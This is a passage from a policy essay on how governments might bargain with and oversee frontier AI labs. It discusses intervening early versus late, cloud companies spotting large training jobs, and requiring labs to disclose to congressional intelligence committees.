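The bargaining model partly supports him. Early on, officials can help a second lab catch up, which shortens $L$, and they can settle terms before the military depends on any lab. Later, they face a lab with a long lead and have mostly crude tools, such as Lutnick's letter. They are also more likely to be frightened by then, so a lab that hides its progress to stay independent could provoke a government takeover.

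Raising the alarm early can also do harm. The workshop's organizers warn that confident talk of a coming American project could lead other countries to start their own. If Washington then reacted to those projects, an American project that was originally unnecessary could come to look necessary. Officials who act early also know less about the technology they are trying to control, and may write rules for the wrong dangers.

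Officials may first hear of a breakthrough from a cloud company. The Cairo Review suggests these companies could become something like regulators, since they run the computers and can see when a customer starts an unusually large job. Amazon has already shown how quickly such a warning can reach the cabinet. But these companies also sell AI, so officials would need some way to check their claims.

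Control depends partly on which officials know what the labs have built. *AI 2027* predicts that public knowledge will lag months behind the labs' internal capabilities, and that a few executives and officials will make the most important decisions with little oversight. If only the White House and one agency know about a model, Congress can't object to the terms they agree on with the lab, and courts won't learn of them. Requiring labs to tell the congressional intelligence committees at the same time as the executive branch would add little burden, and the disclosures could stay secret. The rule would also make it much harder for a president and a chief executive to settle the terms between themselves.
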